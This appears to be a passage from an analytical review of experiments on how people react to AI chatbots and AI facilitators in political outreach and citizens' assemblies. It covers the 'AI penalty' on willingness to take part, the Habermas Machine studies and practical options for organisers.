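The experiment ran in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people in the United Kingdom and 1,800 in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Respondents named a political issue they cared about and then read about a campaign on the other side of it. The campaign would approach them through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, either to inform or to persuade them. Each respondent read only one of the four versions (a between-subjects design), so no respondent could compare the chatbot with a human.

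| Effect of AI in scale points (95% confidence interval) | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (−0.17 to 0.21) | −0.03 (−0.21 to 0.14) |
| Acceptability | −0.58 (−0.72 to −0.45) | −0.55 (−0.67 to −0.43) |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.44 (−0.58 to −0.29) | −0.31 (−0.44 to −0.18) |
| Perceived threat to one's freedom | +0.19 (0.04 to 0.34) | +0.27 (0.13 to 0.42) |
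| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 (0.23 to 0.54) | +0.50 (0.35 to 0.64) |
| Negative view of the organisation responsible | +0.55 (0.43 to 0.68) | +0.48 (0.37 to 0.59) |

In both countries AI lowered acceptability by about 0.4 standard deviations, more than it lowered expected quality in Germany (0.23). This partly addresses a concern about the German design, because people evidently rate AI lower even when they haven't just read about a human doing the same job. But the German effect on willingness (−0.30) lies outside both intervals in the first row.

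Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that few people want to talk to a campaign they disagree with on an issue they care about, so AI could not reduce their willingness much further. I doubt this is the whole explanation. Average willingness to talk was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, not far below the German 3.95. In the UK, it also fell by 0.23 points when the campaign wanted to persuade rather than inform, so it could still fall.

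The campaign's aim is a better clue. The reported coefficients imply that AI lowered British willingness by about 0.23 points when the campaign was meant to inform, and raised it by about 0.17 when it was meant to persuade. The American estimates are −0.11 and +0.15, but the difference between those two could be due to chance. Each of the four estimates has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so none is clearly different from zero. Still, informing people is closer to what an assembly does, and the German estimate of −0.30 is within the margin of error of both countries' estimates for informational campaigns. The new experiment is therefore weaker evidence against a penalty on willingness than the averages suggest.

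Perhaps a chatbot is less off-putting when it is used to change your mind because it is easier to walk away from. British respondents who tend to avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, by 0.15 points for each point on the avoidance scale. AI might similarly attract some people who dread arguing about politics to an assembly, although they would still have to face the other members.

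The experiments also differed in the AI's role. The chatbot was the respondent's conversation partner, whereas in most of the German vignettes AI supported a discussion between people. One would expect stronger objections to talking to a machine, so the lack of an average effect on willingness is more surprising. Prolific users may also be more at ease with AI than the German panel. Because country, year, sample, setting and design all differed, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

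Worry about AI had a more consistent effect. In the US, each extra point of perceived AI risk lowered willingness to talk to the chatbot, relative to a human, by 0.15 points, close to the German 0.125. AI lowered willingness by about 0.18 points for an American one standard deviation more worried than average, and raised it by about 0.22 for one equally far below average. AI could therefore change who is willing to talk without changing how many are, so a deliberative divide doesn't require an average penalty. The British data showed no such pattern for willingness. In both the US and Britain, though, worried people reacted more strongly to AI when judging the outreach's acceptability and the organisation behind it, and when saying whether they would avoid future campaigns.

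This disapproval may not hurt the parties that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. People generally disliked AI in campaigns, and disliked deceptive uses such as deepfakes most. Yet a party that used AI deceptively did not lose favour significantly among its supporters, its opponents or independents. Instead, support rose for stricter regulation, including a complete ban on AI development.

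In the outreach experiment, by contrast, the organisation behind the chatbot lost goodwill. One possible reason is that Americans already have firm views of their parties, whereas respondents knew almost nothing about the campaign in the vignette. Someone who gets a letter from an assembly's organiser may know just as little about the sender.

### What participants think of AI after using it

The best-known evidence in AI's favour comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere designed to find common ground between people who disagree. They published their experiments in 2024, which according to the OECD had 5,734 participants, all in the UK. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works.

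Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the system revises it in response. In the experiments, participants also ranked several of the drafts themselves. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

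Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators. The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight. The findings held in a sample representative of the UK population.

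In their preprint, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that the AI penalty contradicts these results. I don't think it does, because the British groups judged finished texts, whereas the German respondents judged the prospect of a session in which AI did part of the work. A person can dislike the idea of a machine summarising a discussion and still prefer its summary. The Habermas Machine's role was also narrow and didn't include sharing out speaking time or keeping order.

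Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested the effect of labelling a bot as AI in live discussions. In two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it posted an argument that nobody had raised. The second experiment varied whether the bot's name identified it as AI, and whether it appeared as a facilitator or an ordinary participant.

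In that experiment, groups without the bot made an average of 15.4 distinct arguments. Groups with the bot as facilitator averaged 17.4 when its name didn't mention AI and 16.6 when it did, a difference that could be due to chance. But people in groups with the bot felt that the discussion represented them and others less well, by 0.19 standard deviations with or without the AI label. They also saw less opportunity to take part.

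Participants therefore seem to have minded what the bot did more than the fact that it was AI. Perhaps three reminders of what the group had missed made people feel less heard. The result fits Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's worry about voice. But no group had a human posting the same reminders, and a human might have annoyed people just as much.

Evidence from Germany is modestly encouraging. Billen and Bernhard-Rump, in *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, report on a simulated citizens' assembly in which 1,552 people discussed either euthanasia or online alcohol sales for ten days and then voted. Participants who used a version of the platform where AI suggested opposing views to respond to tended to see the discussion as more varied than users of most other versions did. People who lost the vote were more willing to accept the result if they had seen the discussion as varied. Room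 for different views is one of the five qualities that respondents in the AI penalty survey rated in advance, so Germans may find AI more helpful on this point than they expect.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 181 people were shown decisions that went against their preferences. Legitimacy ratings were higher among participants who explored a display of predicted support for the policies alongside personal experiences that an AI interviewer had collected. The other people's stories may explain most of this difference, and a human interviewer could have collected those too.

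Two further projects come closer to ordinary deliberation, although their conference abstracts give no results. Blank (2026), in *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly*, describes a mini-public in a mid-sized German town where members could ask a chatbot about the material experts had provided. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, outline a randomised experiment with about 400 Finnish students. It varies whether AI helps participants learn about the subject and whether it helps them bring their views together.

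### How satisfied participants and reluctant invitees fit together

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that using an AI facilitator might make people more supportive, but people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience.

Average satisfaction can also rise just because critics stay away. Suppose 100 people would join an assembly with human facilitators, and half of them are sceptical of AI. If AI ran the discussion and all 100 still came, the sceptics would rate it 4 out of 7 and the others 6, for an average of 5. If half the sceptics stayed at home, the average would rise to 5.3, although nobody would have had a better discussion. An organiser who relied on feedback forms would conclude that the AI was a success.

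Experiments avoid this distortion if researchers recruit people first and then decide at random who gets the AI, as Vuk and colleagues did. Their results still apply only to people willing to join such a study.

None of these studies measured how many people accept a real invitation that mentions AI, and stated interest is only a rough guide to that. In the German survey, AI reduced the share of interested people by about a sixth. If real invitations showed the same drop, an organiser who normally gets 500 volunteers from 10,000 letters would get about 420, and would need about 1,900 more letters to make up the difference. The extra letters would be a modest expense, but they wouldn't correct the shortage of AI sceptics among the volunteers.

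### Have attitudes changed since February 2025?

The German survey is almost two years old, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggested three ways opinion might develop. It could worsen if AI took people's jobs or got out of control, or improve if AI made them better off. AI could also become so ordinary that people's views of it no longer affected whether they joined a discussion.

Pew's polls suggest that American opinion of AI was stable up to June 2026, but American opinion is a poor guide to German opinion. The 2026 outreach experiment found higher perceived AI risk in the US (5.15 out of 7) and the UK (5.07) than the 2025 survey found in Germany (4.58). The questions and samples differed, so the gap may not reflect a real difference between the countries or a change over time.

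A moderate shift in opinion wouldn't alter the penalty much. At the German rate of 0.125 points for each point of perceived risk, a half-point rise in perceived risk would increase the penalty from 0.30 to about 0.36. If nothing else changed, perceived risk would have to fall by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale to remove the penalty. Both figures assume that changing people's views would change their willingness, which the survey couldn't test.

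### What organisers can do

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn organisers about the penalty but give them little advice on how to deal with it. In the abstract of their published article, they call for efforts to address people's perceptions of AI directly. They also want researchers to test the penalty with real invitations. Other authors give more detailed advice, but they don't show that following it would make anyone more likely to accept an invitation.

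Hiding the AI is a poor option. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that rules in the US, the EU and the UK are moving towards requiring disclosure of AI in political communication, and people who found out later would have good reason to distrust the result. The OECD's *What can governments do?*, a chapter of its 2026 report, recommends openness and a way for citizens to complain and seek redress. It also suggests publicising how government use of AI can improve outcomes for citizens.

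The German survey gives some reason to doubt that publicity will be enough, because the penalty remained even though the vignettes presented the AI's task as useful. An invitation could instead cover what the vignettes left out, such as who checks the AI's summaries and what members can do if a summary misrepresents them. That seems more promising to me, but it is a guess.

Practitioners often struggle to explain how and why they use AI, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. The paper calls for guidance that helps participants judge the AI's role for themselves rather than coaxing them into accepting it. It also warns that where distrust of AI is already high, using it could damage trust in the whole process.

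Another common suggestion, made by Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, is to make AI assistance optional rather than the default. This is easy with a chatbot like the one in Blank's mini-public, which members could ignore. It is much harder with a summary of the whole discussion, because one person's refusal doesn't stop the AI from processing everyone else's words or shaping what the group reads. German respondents were most reluctant to give AI shared tasks of this kind. An organiser could set up separate groups without AI, but that would take the sceptics out of the conversations where others most need to hear them.

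For shared tasks, it may help more to give people control over the result. Chwalisz and colleagues object to handing a language model the transcripts and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners told them that this puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. They would rather have a facilitator check a first draft and the group revise it. The Habermas Machine experiments provide some evidence for revision. Participants approved more of the group statement after they had criticised it and the system had revised it, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort. This shows that revision helps people already taking part, and organisers could at least truthfully promise it in an invitation.

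The sources disagree about how much AI should do. Chwalisz and colleagues would use it to transcribe discussions or prompt an inexperienced facilitator, but not to replace the facilitator or write the group's consensus. They value assemblies partly because members learn to listen, argue and reach agreement, and a machine-written statement can be popular even if nobody has learned to do this. Both sides have a stake in the question, since one co-author of the DemocracyNext paper runs Dembrane, whose AI tools the paper discusses favourably, and most of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine paper work for Google DeepMind.

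Current practice doesn't follow the preferences of the German respondents. The OECD's review, prepared with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examined 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. Analysing what citizens have said was among the most common uses, along with virtual assistants and translation. Since 32 of the 50 cases were pilots or one-off projects, many organisers could still easily change their approach if they found that AI was keeping people away.

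The strongest argument for accepting some penalty is scale. Enríquez and colleagues point out that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, while AI could sort contributions from thousands of people at little extra cost for each. They acknowledge that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't show that such systems already work reliably elsewhere. If AI made room for 10,000 participants instead of 100, far more people would be heard even if a sixth of them dropped out, but it would still matter who dropped out. The OECD recommends using some of the money saved by AI to fund in-person and low-tech formats for people with poor digital access or skills. The same formats could also reach people who would rather not have AI involved.
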